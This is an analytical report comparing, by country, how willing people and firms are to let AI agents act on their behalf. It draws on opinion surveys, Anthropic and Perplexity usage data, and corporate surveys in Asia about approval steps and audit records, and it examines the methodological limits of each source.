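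*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum with 503 participants from representative samples in India and the United States. Participants read briefing materials that outside experts had checked for balance, discussed them in small groups and questioned specialists. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action.

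Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), a summary by one of the companies involved, adds that people in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted agents to ask users about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language. A developer who set approval steps by country would go against this preference, even if the national averages were accurate.

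Such opinions can change quickly. At an earlier forum, in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, and around 1,000 others answered the same surveys without taking part. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that, after the discussions, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent. A few discussions shouldn't change deep national values, so surveys about agents probably measure, in part, how familiar people are with them. Participants still wanted agents to be transparent and to ask for consent.

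### Emerging economies and democracy

General attitudes to AI differ much more than the wish for approval. The widest survey of them is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* compares emerging and advanced economies:

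| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | Three in five | Two in five |
| Report AI literacy | 64% | 46% |
| Have had AI training | 50% | 32% |
| Report benefits from AI | 82% | 65% |

Gillespie explains this by arguing that AI offers people in emerging economies more relative to what they already have, and matters more to their countries' economic development. For example, an AI tutor is worth more to a family that can't afford a human one. This would make people in poorer countries more willing to delegate even if values didn't differ between countries.

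Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, propose a political explanation. They took the national averages from Gillespie and colleagues' survey and compared them with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less. This table gives the change in each attitude for one extra point of democracy:

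| Attitude | Democracy alone | With demographics and income | With AI literacy | With all of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

About two-thirds of the link between democracy and acceptance disappears when the model includes all the variables. In the small link that remains, a score five points higher on the democracy index, roughly the distance from a flawed or partly authoritarian system to a full democracy, is associated with scores 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the attitude scales.

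The final figure for trust is no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that democracy matters is weakest for the measure closest to delegation. The trust questions cover, among other things, whether people would rely on an AI's output and give it information about themselves so that it could carry out a task. The acceptance question covers only whether they approve of AI being used.

Kiss and Rosa-García found the same pattern when they used other democracy indices, when they used democracy scores from 2017 (before the AI boom), and when they left out the undemocratic outliers, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. For acceptance and trustworthiness, the pattern also held after they added a country index of individualism, which is evidence against the idea that democracy is merely standing in for individualism. But they warn that the countries with missing individualism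 scores were not a random selection.

Adding democracy to the comparison also reduced the extra acceptance of AI in emerging economies by 35 to 40 percent. This does not show that politics causes that share of the difference, because democracy, income, education and age tend to go together. The full model also has 11 predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor, so small changes in the data can move part of the estimated effect from one predictor to another.

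They suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials may be less bothered by opaque decisions by software, or that people who defer to authority also defer to AI. Both explanations resemble the power distance explanation for pilots. The study did not measure how individuals feel about opaque decisions or authority, so it cannot test either one. People in an authoritarian country might also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, in which case the survey would overstate their acceptance of it.

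### Who answers, and how

All the large surveys recruited people online, which affects the results differently in different countries. EY warns that its results for India, mainland China, Brazil and Japan represent internet users rather than the whole population. In countries where many people are offline, those who join online panels are likely to be younger, better educated and more urban than average. Quotas for age, gender and region can't fully correct this, because a 50-year-old villager who joins an online panel isn't typical of villagers that age.

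Surveying only people who are online could reverse the ranking of two countries, as an invented example shows. In country J, half of adults are online, and 60 percent of those online would let an agent act for them, compared with 30 percent of those offline. In country K, 95 percent of adults are online, and the shares willing are 48 percent of those online and 30 percent of those offline. An online survey would put J ahead by 12 points, but among all adults K is ahead, with 47 percent against 45.

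An online sample suits a company that sells AI agents, because people without internet access won't be its customers. But it is wrong for drawing conclusions about national culture, because using one means comparing most of the population in one country with a select group in another.

Response style could also account for part of the difference. Yankouskaya and colleagues' four statements all describe accepting AI, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements would raise a country's score on all four. They found that a single factor fits the answers for all four roles well, and they interpret it as a general willingness to delegate. A habit of agreeing would fit just as well, and the two explanations can't be separated because none of the statements is reverse-worded.

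The comparison of emerging and advanced economies has a similar problem. The gaps in trust, literacy, training and benefits are all between 17 and 20 points, even though the questions cover different things. This could be because people in one group give more favourable answers in general, or because they really do have more training, know more and benefit more. The answers about training are the best evidence for the second explanation, because people either had training or didn't.

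Democracy alone explains 49 percent of the variation in acceptance of AI between countries, and adding measures of AI literacy raises this to 88 percent. Literacy could be the main reason that countries differ, but respondents rated their own AI knowledge and skill in the same survey as their acceptance of AI. A national habit of giving high ratings would raise both, which complicates the use of literacy as a control.

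Blackbox's results are harder to attribute to a tendency to agree with survey questions. More people in mainland China than in Hong Kong said that a label for verified agents would make them more comfortable (82 percent against 74), but slightly fewer wanted to approve an agent's actions first. If mainland respondents tended to agree with everything, both figures should have been higher there.

### Why the leftover difference is not a measure of culture

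Differences between countries that remain after researchers adjust for individual traits are not necessarily cultural. Yankouskaya and colleagues write of "contextual or cultural factors". The leftover difference, $u$ in their model, contains everything that varies by country and isn't among their predictors, which leave out age, education, income and experience with AI.

For example, people may be more willing to accept an AI doctor where human doctors are scarce or expensive, even if their values are the same as elsewhere. In the model, that difference would be part of $u$. $u$ would also include the effects of how well AI worked in the national language in 2023, whether patients can sue over a bad diagnosis, how the question sounds in translation, and who joined the online panel.

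Adjusting for these traits can also remove some of the effect of culture. Adding them to the model reduced the variance between countries by 28 percent, from 0.75 to 0.54. The most important trait was trust in online information. If people in one country trust what they read online because they were brought up to trust strangers and institutions, culture accounts for part of that reduction. The remaining difference between countries could therefore be larger or smaller than the true effect of culture.

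Because $u$ has one value per country for all four roles, it also can't represent a country that welcomes AI doctors but refuses AI teachers. Such a country would look average. Yet a cultural explanation ought to predict this kind of pattern, for example if teachers have great moral authority and people see doctors as technicians.

A direct test would measure the supposed cause in each respondent. If high power distance makes people more willing to delegate, respondents who score high on it should be more willing than their compatriots, and adding those scores to the model should shrink the variance between countries. Migrants would provide another test, much as multinationals did for Bloom and colleagues. A survey could compare people of Indian and Japanese origin in one city, who have the same doctors, laws and apps. If their willingness to hand over a role still differed as it does between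 India and Japan, culture would be a much better explanation of that difference than it is of the 30-point gap.

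## What records of AI use show by country, 2025–2026

Two AI companies have published comparisons between countries based on what their users hand over to AI, whereas surveys measure what people say they would hand over. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that people leave more to Claude in countries where it is less widely used. Perplexity, an AI search company, found that people in richer countries use its browser agent more.

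### How Anthropic labels a conversation

Anthropic publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index. Its two main comparisons between countries each use about a million conversations from Claude's website and apps, one set from a week in August 2025 and the other from a week in November. Claude labels the conversations, and the researchers work with the totals. In the September 2025 report, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divide conversations into five types:

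| Group | Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Translating a document |
| Automation | Feedback loop | The user hands over a task, then sends back results or corrections | Editing an email, then making it more casual |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Asking how a mortgage works |
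| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude work on something together | Drafting a speech paragraph by paragraph |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Asking for mistakes in a finished budget |

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) added a separate autonomy score, from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. In Anthropic's example, the request "Translate this paragraph into French" is automation because Claude does the whole task, but its autonomy is low because the original text leaves Claude little to decide.

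Directive requests and autonomy do not always rise together. Businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude gave it less autonomy on average than people using the website and apps did, even though they made directive requests more often (64 percent of the time in November, compared with 32 percent). Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that augmentation and autonomy had both risen slightly by February.

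Neither measure records whether Claude needed approval before acting. In an ordinary chat, Claude produces text and the user decides what to do with it. A high score might reflect Claude choosing the design of a website, even if it couldn't publish the site without asking.

### Less use per head, more delegation

To compare countries of different sizes, Appel and colleagues use an index:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude use}}{\text{country's share of the working-age population}}$$

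A country with an index of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its population. In August 2025, the index was 7.00 in Israel, 4.57 in Singapore, 3.62 in the United States, 1.86 in Japan and 0.27 in India.

Countries also use Claude for different things. More than half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. If people everywhere delegate coding more than they delegate writing, that alone would give India a high automation share. Appel and colleagues therefore estimated the automation share they would expect from each country's mix of tasks.

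Suppose 60 percent of a country's conversations are about coding and 40 percent are about writing, and that the worldwide automation rates for these tasks are 55 and 40 percent. The expected automation share is

$$0.6 \times 55 + 0.4 \times 40 = 49 \text{ percent}$$

If the actual share is 54 percent, users there automate five percentage points more than expected from their tasks. Appel and colleagues adjusted the usage index in a similar way, then compared the two adjusted measures. Countries with less use per person had more automation, and differences in use accounted for 39 percent of the remaining variation in automation.

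Anthropic's summary of the report misstates the size of this effect. It says that a 1 percent increase in use per head goes with a roughly 3 percent reduction in automation. If that were true, a country with twice the use per head of another would have about an eighth of the other's automation share, or 6 percent instead of 49. But in the full report, almost every country is within about 15 percentage points of the share its tasks predict.

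The mistake seems to come from confusing a one percent increase in the index with a one-point increase. The chart plots the index itself, and the regression coefficient is −3.112, so each extra point is associated with about 3.1 percentage points less automation. For a country with an index of 1, a 1 percent increase in use would be associated with a fall of only 0.03 percentage points. The gap between India's index and that of the United States corresponds to a noticeable difference in automation of about 10 percentage points, assuming the same mix of tasks, but users in both countries would still do plenty of both automation and augmentation.

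Anthropic found a similar pattern in the November data. Users in countries with more use per head automated less and gave Claude less decision-making autonomy. Anthropic did not adjust the autonomy comparison for tasks.

India's average autonomy score was 3.60, compared with 3.38 worldwide, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. India ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per head. Anthropic suggests that Indian professionals are "trusting AI to make decisions". They may be, but people also delegate when they are short of time or can't do the task themselves.

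The pattern was not statistically significant among US states. Anthropic suggests that there were too few states, or that income and types of use vary too little within the country. The number of states is probably not the whole explanation, because a correlation as strong as the one for automation between countries in August (about −0.63) would almost certainly be detectable among 50 states. The index of use per head also varied widely within the United States in August, from 0.21 to 3.82.

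If heavier use itself led people to delegate less, the same pattern should have appeared among the states. The cause is therefore more likely something that differs mainly between countries, such as income, language, schooling or national culture.

Later reports have not updated the comparison in their main chapters. The March 2026 report compares how much countries use Claude and shows that use had become slightly more concentrated in the leading countries. In the June report, Anthropic cites the earlier finding that people in lower-income economies automate more, but does not test it again. The country results on delegation are therefore based on data from two weeks in 2025.

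Two weeks is a short period to measure, because habits can change quickly. The directive share of conversations worldwide rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Anthropic thinks new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. That seven-point fall in three months is more than two-thirds of the automation gap implied by the difference in use between India and the United States.

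### An agent that acts in the browser

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers millions of users of Comet, Perplexity's web browser, between July and October 2025. Comet's built-in assistant can click through websites, send emails and make purchases. Yang and colleagues counted a request as "agentic" only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, so searching the web for an answer did not count.

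Across the 100 countries with the most agent users, the number of agent users per million people was strongly correlated with income per head (0.85) and average years of education (0.75). The correlations for the number of agentic requests were almost the same (0.86 and 0.75).

These figures combine two things:

$$\frac{\text{agent users}}{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{Comet users}}{\text{population}} \times \frac{\text{agent users}}{\text{Comet users}}$$

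The first fraction on the right is the share of people who use the browser, and the second is the share of those users who let its agent act. Suppose a rich country has 10,000 Comet users per million people and 30 percent of them use the agent, while a poor country has 1,000 and 60 percent use it. The rich country has 3,000 agent users per million and the poor one has 600, although Comet users in the poor country are twice as likely to let the agent act. Yang and colleagues compare agent users with Comet users for different occupations, but their country figures compare agent users with the whole population.

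People in richer countries may simply use more AI products of every kind, which could explain much of the difference between countries in agent use. Income accounts for 71 percent of the variation between countries in Claude use per head and 73 percent of the variation in Comet agent users per head.

Price may also have strengthened the link with income. Comet was first available only to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. Perplexity opened it to subscribers on a $20 plan in August, starting in the United States, and to university students in September. It opened to everyone else on October 2, three weeks before the study ended. People in the groups admitted before October were a third of all users but made two-thirds of the agentic requests.

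The requests often involved little risk. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent, followed by summarising research and editing documents, at about 7 percent each. Searching for products was also in the top ten, but buying them was not. People in a country could therefore make many agentic requests even if few of them let the agent spend money.

Users didn't always choose to delegate. Perplexity's software predicts from each request whether the user wants the agent to act, and at the chosen setting about one in ten of its positive predictions is wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn against using their results to judge the balance between automation and augmentation. If someone did most of a project by hand and gave the agent only a few small steps, the project would look fully automated in Comet's records.

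### Why both results can be true

The Comet study measures how many people use an agent, while Anthropic's scores measure how much users leave to Claude in each conversation. Agent use can therefore rise with income while autonomy per conversation falls. In August 2025, Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per working-age person as Indians did. Indians gave Claude more autonomy per conversation than average, but Americans very likely still left more decisions to it per person because they used it so much more.

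People who want to delegate may also leave the chatbot for an agent. Suppose 40 out of 100 Claude users in each of two countries like to delegate whole tasks. In the richer country, 20 of those 40 switch to a paid agent, while nobody switches in the poorer country. Of the 80 people still using the chatbot in the richer country, 20 delegate whole tasks, or 25 percent, compared with 40 percent in the poorer country. The richer country would look more cautious in the chat records, even though people in both countries are equally willing to delegate.

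Anthropic reported in March that coding was moving from its chatbot to more automated products, including Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The September and January country comparisons cover only the chatbot, so they miss coding done in those other products. Adjusting for the mix of tasks wouldn't solve this problem, because the programmers who stay with the chatbot may be the ones who prefer to work step by step.

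In the June report, Claude's autonomy varied by product and was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they produced the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap between India and the world average was smaller, at 0.22 points, although Anthropic measured it at a different time, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

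Surveys only partly match the records. People in emerging economies say they trust AI more, which fits the higher automation in countries where fewer people use Claude. But EY's survey classes India as a "Pioneer" market and Australia and New Zealand as "Lagging" ones. In Claude use per head, Australia and New Zealand ranked third and fourth in the world, and India ranked near the bottom.

The main reason is probably that the two sources count different people. EY's Indian respondents were internet users, while Anthropic divides Claude use by the whole working-age population, including people who have never been online. Anthropic's figure also leaves out use of other chatbots. Autonomy per conversation is the more relevant measure for a company choosing default settings for its existing users, while a government estimating how common agents are would need use per head.

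### Possible explanations for the difference in delegation

Appel and colleagues suggest that the first people in a country to use AI may automate more. These early adopters would make up most of the users in countries where few people use Claude. But Anthropic's March report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to make directive requests than newer users.

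These findings are compatible if a country's early users are not necessarily experienced users. A programmer in Nigeria might be among the first people there to use Claude and still have signed up last week. If countries with little use have a larger share of new accounts, inexperience could explain some of their extra automation. Comparing users in different countries who signed up in the same month would test this. The March figures are also biased, because the experienced group excludes people who were dissatisfied and left.

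Anthropic points out that ability to pay differs between countries, and that the free version of Claude may suit coursework better than complex professional work. Usage limits might also encourage people to ask for a complete answer at once rather than over several messages, though Anthropic has not tested this.

Coursework is a more common use of AI in poorer countries. Anthropic notes that Microsoft also found more AI use for school there. More coursework could raise or lower the automation share, because a student might ask for a finished essay, which is automation, or for an explanation, which is learning. The adjustment for tasks may not separate these cases well because it uses a list of American job tasks, in which much of students' coursework falls in the same broad category as teachers' lesson materials. In India, however, coursework's share was only 1.6 percentage points above the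 world average, too little to explain much of the difference in autonomy.

**Task mix.** Software made up 45 percent of Indian use in November, the highest share of any country, compared with about a third worldwide. But a large group of software requests in Anthropic's data had an average autonomy score of 3.5, compared with 3.4 for all requests. If that score holds for software in general, India's extra software work would raise its average by about 0.02 points, less than a tenth of the gap.

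Task size could matter more than subject. Anthropic estimates that Indian users' tasks would take a person 3.8 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours worldwide. "Debugging" can mean correcting one line or reorganising an entire program, and reorganising a program leaves far more to decide. Adjusting for task type doesn't remove this difference in size.

**Income and working conditions.** In the earlier model of approval steps, higher wages lead to less checking, but Claude's records seem to show the opposite. This could be partly because checking works only if the user can spot mistakes. Someone who asks for code in a language she can't read, for example, gains little from reviewing it. Claude judged that people could have done 84.6 percent of the Indian tasks without AI, compared with 87.9 percent worldwide.

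The work itself may also be easier to hand over in some countries. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in high-income countries said AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work on its own than people elsewhere did. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates that were lower by the same amount than those of people in their first year. Users in poorer countries could therefore delegate more partly because they are earlier in their careers. Delegating could also come first, with people learning how much AI can do by handing over whole tasks.

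*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) supports the idea that the same task can differ between countries. It uses judgments about which tasks AI could automate in each country, rather than records of use. Among tasks that AI could affect, the share it could take over but not assist with was larger in countries with lower incomes and less effective governments. Tasks that AI could only assist with were more common where the judgments mentioned local knowledge, safety rules or the need for a person to be accountable. For example, an accountant who must sign a tax return has a reason to stay involved whatever her attitude to machines.

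Appel and colleagues also mention cultural factors, but the reports don't measure culture and so can't show how much it contributes. In the pilot surveys, it was similarly hard to separate power distance from income.

Comparing countries with similar incomes and similar use would be a better test. Japan and Germany had almost the same usage index in August 2025, at 1.86 and 1.84. If Japanese users consistently left more to Claude than German users with similar experience, on the same plans and doing tasks of the same length, low adoption couldn't explain the difference. The country data Anthropic has released would allow a first comparison, but not one that follows individual users.

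### Who and what the records leave out

Claude's users are not a random sample of any country. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, which has some of the highest rates of agent use in surveys. It also removes conversations that come through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so its data should exclude most people who reach Claude from China that way. The Comet study excludes business accounts and anyone who refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. If people in some countries refuse more often, the study may leave out more of the cautious users in those countries.

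Anthropic infers the country from the IP address, so conversations by a Brazilian living in Lisbon count as Portuguese use, which is a problem for measuring the influence of the culture people grew up in. Each conversation counts separately, so a few heavy users can influence the average for a small country. Anthropic includes countries with as few as 200 conversations. With 200 independent conversations, an automation share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, more than twice the difference associated with one point on the usage index.

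Abuse can also distort the figures. Appel and colleagues found signs of coordinated abuse in Utah, where the directive share was much higher than average. Anthropic left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of the January comparisons because so much of their traffic was abusive.

The labels also depend on which version of Claude assigns them. When Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with an older model, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49. Such errors could distort the ranking of countries if they differ between languages. For example, Claude might read a short request in Korean as an order and a longer, politer version in English as an invitation to collaborate, even if both users wanted the same thing. Anthropic checked its newer measures, including autonomy, against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations and describes them as "directionally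 accurate". But a small set is unlikely to show whether a score of 3.6 means the same in Hindi, Portuguese and English.

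## How companies in Asia use and supervise AI agents, 2025–2026

Employers usually decide how much autonomy an AI agent has at work. A retailer might let an agent pay refunds of up to 50 euros but require it to send larger claims to a clerk and log every decision. Company surveys often fail to separate three questions: whether a firm has agents, what those agents may do without approval, and whether anyone can check afterwards what they did. A retailer that made a clerk approve every refund would still have an agent, but the agent would have very little autonomy.

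### Official figures on AI in business

*企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), a chapter of the annual communications white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, compares Japanese firms with American, German and Chinese ones. It counts firms as users if they use generative AI for at least one task. The last three rows of this table cover only firms that were making an organised effort to use AI.

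| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for at least one task | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 98.1% |
| Same measure a year earlier | 55.2% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| Are using it to change the whole company | 21.5% | 35.6% | 20.7% | 40.9% |
| Have no organised effort to use it | 27.0% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Connect it to company data | 24.5% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 73.0% |
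| Give staff the means to build AI apps or agents | 15.3% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Regularly check AI products after launch | 29.1% | 45.7% | 42.2% | 51.9% |

Japan's gap with the United States shrank from 35 percentage points to fewer than five in a year. Long-standing values don't explain such a fast change well. The remaining differences are mostly in how far firms have built AI into their work, and they don't separate Asia from the West. Japan and Germany have similar shares of firms using AI to change the whole company, while China is closer to the United States.

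The headline figure is also a poor measure of how companies use agents. About 70 percent of Japanese firms used generative AI for meeting minutes and emails, its most common use, but only 11 percent had reorganised that work around AI. The white paper describes an agent at Daikin, which makes air conditioners, that suggests the cause of a machine fault and what to do about it. It also describes an agent sold by Gen-AX, a SoftBank subsidiary, that answers customers' calls and makes entries in company systems while another AI monitors and controls it in real time. Both companies would count as users of AI, although Gen-AX's agent has far more autonomy.

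The sample also favours firms likely to use AI. According to the survey's notes on method, *国内外における最新の情報通信技術の研究開発及びデジタル活用の動向に関する調査研究* (2026), the respondents were managers at firms with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise. The survey questioned 515 managers in Japan and 309 in each of the other countries through online panels in January and February 2026.

Large firms made up 81 percent of the Chinese sample and 69 percent of the Japanese one, but this explains little of the difference in how many firms had a policy of using generative AI. In Japan, 74.0 percent of large firms and 58.1 percent of small ones had such a policy, whether for active or limited use. If the Japanese sample had China's mix of firm sizes, its average would rise only from about 69 to 71 percent, compared with 95 percent in China.

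Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA (2025), reports that 14.5 percent of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5 percent of larger ones had adopted AI in 2024. *Amid worries of a bubble, Singapore grows AI adoption* (Siew, 2025) reports that the rate for larger firms was 44 percent a year earlier. These figures cover AI in general rather than agents, but they show a 48-point gap between smaller and larger firms within Singapore. By comparison, the four countries in the Japanese survey differ by at most 12 points in the share of firms using generative AI for at least one task.

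In a separate survey for IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025), 73.8 percent of workers said they used AI tools at work. This can be true even if few small firms have adopted AI, because larger firms each employ many people and employees can use chatbots that their firm hasn't adopted.

### What agents may do without approval

Commercial surveys cover agents more directly, but their sponsors usually have a commercial interest in the results. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries for its *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). Three-quarters of them worked at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to KPMG's summary of the American results (2026). Of the 559 executives in Australia, China (with Hong Kong and Taiwan), India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, 32 percent said their firms were scaling agents across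 several functions. The share was highest in South Korea, at 41 percent.

KPMG also asked how people and agents would work together over the next two to three years. In Asia-Pacific, 38 percent expected agents to take the lead in managing projects, compared with 30 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 23 percent in the Americas. These are forecasts, and executives who expect agents to lead projects in 2028 may still require human approval for everything agents do today.

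In KPMG's first global survey of this kind, 35 percent of firms in the Americas were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with 23 percent in Asia-Pacific. These results don't support KPMG's description of Asia-Pacific as deploying AI the fastest, and there was no earlier round from which to measure speed.

The American lead may partly reflect firm size. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), the next round, included American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and companies elsewhere with at least $50 million. If KPMG used the same rule in the first round, it compared very large American firms with a broader group of Asian ones.

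Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, commissioned a survey of 919 senior leaders involved in developing or introducing agents at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. About 200 were in Asia-Pacific, according to *Asia-Pacific firms hit tech hurdles scaling agentic AI* (Lagonsin, 2026). Dynatrace (2026) reports that, worldwide, people verified 69 percent of agents' decisions and only 13 percent of organisations used fully autonomous agents. But "verified" could mean that a manager looked through a list of payments the next day, or that a manager approved a payment beforehand, and only approval beforehand limits what the agent can do.

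OutSystems, which sells a platform for building software, surveyed 1,879 IT leaders, including 527 in India, Australia and Japan. Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* reports that 96 percent of organisations worldwide used agents "in some capacity", and 52 percent relied on a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which agents act with less direct oversight but people keep supervisory control.

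Blackbox conducted the most useful survey for Asia with the Singapore Fintech Association between April and June 2026, for Sumsub. FutureCIO's *Organisations hold back on scaling agentic AI due to trust issues* (2026) describes the respondents as 720 business decision-makers responsible for AI strategy and oversight. They came from four sectors (finance, IT, e-commerce, and mobility and delivery) and nine markets, which did not include South Korea or Japan.

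| Survey | Whether firms have agents | What agents may do without approval | Whether anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, Asia-Pacific | 32% are scaling them across functions | Asked only about expectations | 68% say they have the governance to manage AI risks |
| Dynatrace, worldwide | Sample chosen because they work on agents | 13% use fully autonomous agents | People verify 69% of decisions, before or after |
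| OutSystems, worldwide | 96% use them in some capacity | 52% let them act under human supervision | 12% have a central platform to manage them |
| Blackbox, Asia-Pacific | 94% in Singapore use or are piloting them | 31% have AI start or finish multi-step tasks with limited human input | 50% can reconstruct a decision |

Of these figures, Blackbox's 31 percent comes closest to measuring how much autonomy companies in Asia grant AI agents. It is much lower than the share of firms that have agents, even though the respondents worked in sectors that use a lot of AI. It is also imprecise, because "limited human input" could mean one approval at the end or none at all.

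Firms in the same survey were much readier to describe AI as autonomous when Blackbox asked about particular functions:

| Function in which AI has an autonomous role | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Operations and workflow processing | 68% |
| Customer service and support | 63% |
| Internal decisions and analytics | 53% |
| Software and engineering | 42% |
| Fraud, money laundering and risk monitoring | 39% |
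| Compliance and case review | 35% |
| Payments and financial transactions | 20% |

If 68 percent of firms give AI an autonomous role in operations but only 31 percent let it carry out multi-step tasks with limited input, many of those roles must be narrow. For example, software that sorts incoming complaints without human approval has an autonomous role but performs a single step. Like the consumers in Blackbox's earlier survey, companies are especially cautious about payments.

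### Confidence and records

In Blackbox's company survey, 95 percent of firms were confident that they could explain an AI decision, but only half could reconstruct how the AI had reached one, and 38 percent had a tamper-proof record. So at least 45 percent of the firms were confident without being able to reconstruct a decision, and at least 57 percent were confident without a tamper-proof record.

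The wording may explain part of this gap. In Sumsub's *APAC State of Digital Trust*, the 95 percent is the share of organisations that can explain "what their AI does", which is easier than explaining a particular decision. The retailer's manager could truthfully say that the agent refunds damaged goods under 50 euros. But to explain why a customer received 500 euros, the manager would need to know what the agent had read, which rule it had applied and who had given it permission to pay.

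Many companies also do not need tamper-proof records for everyday work. An ordinary log would usually be enough to find a software fault, though it would be less convincing in a dispute if the company could have edited it. In financial services, 68 percent of firms kept audit trails of AI decisions, but only 41 percent had tamper-proof ones.

Still, being unable to reconstruct decisions is a problem for firms that remove approval steps. A clerk who approves refunds may catch a wrong one before the money leaves. Without that check, the firm has to find the mistake later, and if the record is missing, it might not be able to tell how often the agent repeated it. Six in ten respondents had already seen an autonomous AI action go wrong, and more than nine in ten said they had used an AI system beyond its original purpose in the past year.

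KPMG's second-quarter survey of 2,145 senior leaders worldwide suggests that the rules for human intervention are often vague too. In that survey, 35 percent said it was very clear where people should override, review or correct AI outputs. FutureCIO also cites a survey by Forrester for Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems. Among 409 IT decision-makers in Asia-Pacific, Europe and North America, 86 percent said their organisations had deployed agents, but only 34 percent trusted the agents' actions.

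Sumsub, which sells a way to link an AI agent's actions to a verified person, reports that 99 percent of the firms would adopt a way to prove every AI action. The survey question seems not to have mentioned a price, and firms could agree without committing to anything.

Sumsub's country scores need even more caution. Sumsub's *94% of Singapore Businesses Are Using Agentic AI* (2026) ranks nine markets on a "governance" benchmark, with Thailand first at 70.3 and Malaysia last at 62.4. The benchmark covers autonomy (how far AI acts independently), responsibility (how clearly someone owns the outcome) and traceability (how well the firm can reconstruct a decision). The regional figures match a simple average:

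$$\frac{69.9 + 70.3 + 61.0}{3} = 67.1$$

A firm that gave its AI more autonomy and changed nothing else would therefore get a higher governance score. If its autonomy score rose by 12 points and its traceability score fell by 9, its overall score would still rise by one point, even though the firm would be letting agents do more and be less able to trace what they had done.

Singapore scored 65.6, below the regional average. Sumsub attributes this to the country's advanced regulation, which gives firms demanding standards to judge themselves by. Blackbox Research's *Six Takeaways from Sumsub APAC Multiverse 2026 on Governing Agentic AI* (2026) offers the same interpretation, and adds that a high score could reflect real capability, a lower standard or limited awareness of the risks. If they are right, the ranking can't show which country's firms supervise agents best. Auditors could find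 out by trying to reconstruct the same number of agent decisions at firms in each country.

Even the reported percentages are uncertain. Sumsub reports that 29 percent of e-commerce firms use independent audits, while Blackbox reports 39 percent for what appears to be the same measure. If Blackbox divided its sample equally among markets, each had about 80 respondents, so a result of 50 percent for one country would have a margin of error of 11 points.

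### Why adoption figures differ so much

Surveys taken within months of each other report very different levels of adoption in the same country. In Japan, JIPDEC, a foundation that promotes the use of information technology, surveyed more than 1,100 companies in January 2026. *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (入谷, 2026) reports that 36 percent were able to use AI at the business level. In Singapore, ServiceNow, which sells office automation software, polled 200 leaders. *Agentic AI adoption in Singapore more than doubles in 2026* (HRD, 2026) reports that 51 percent of their organisations had deployed agentic AI, up from 22 percent in 2025.

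| Country | What counted as adoption | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Generative AI in at least one task | Managers at firms already digitalising | 86.4% |
| Japan | AI used at the level of the business | More than 1,100 companies | 36% |
| Singapore | Using or piloting multi-step AI | Decision-makers for AI in four sectors | 94% |
| Singapore | Agentic AI deployed | 200 leaders | 51% |

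The definition probably explains most of the Japanese difference. A company whose staff use a chatbot to tidy meeting minutes meets the white paper's definition but would have little reason to say it uses AI at the level of the business. Similarly, a bank where three people are testing an agent on old data counts as "using or piloting" but should not count as "deployed".

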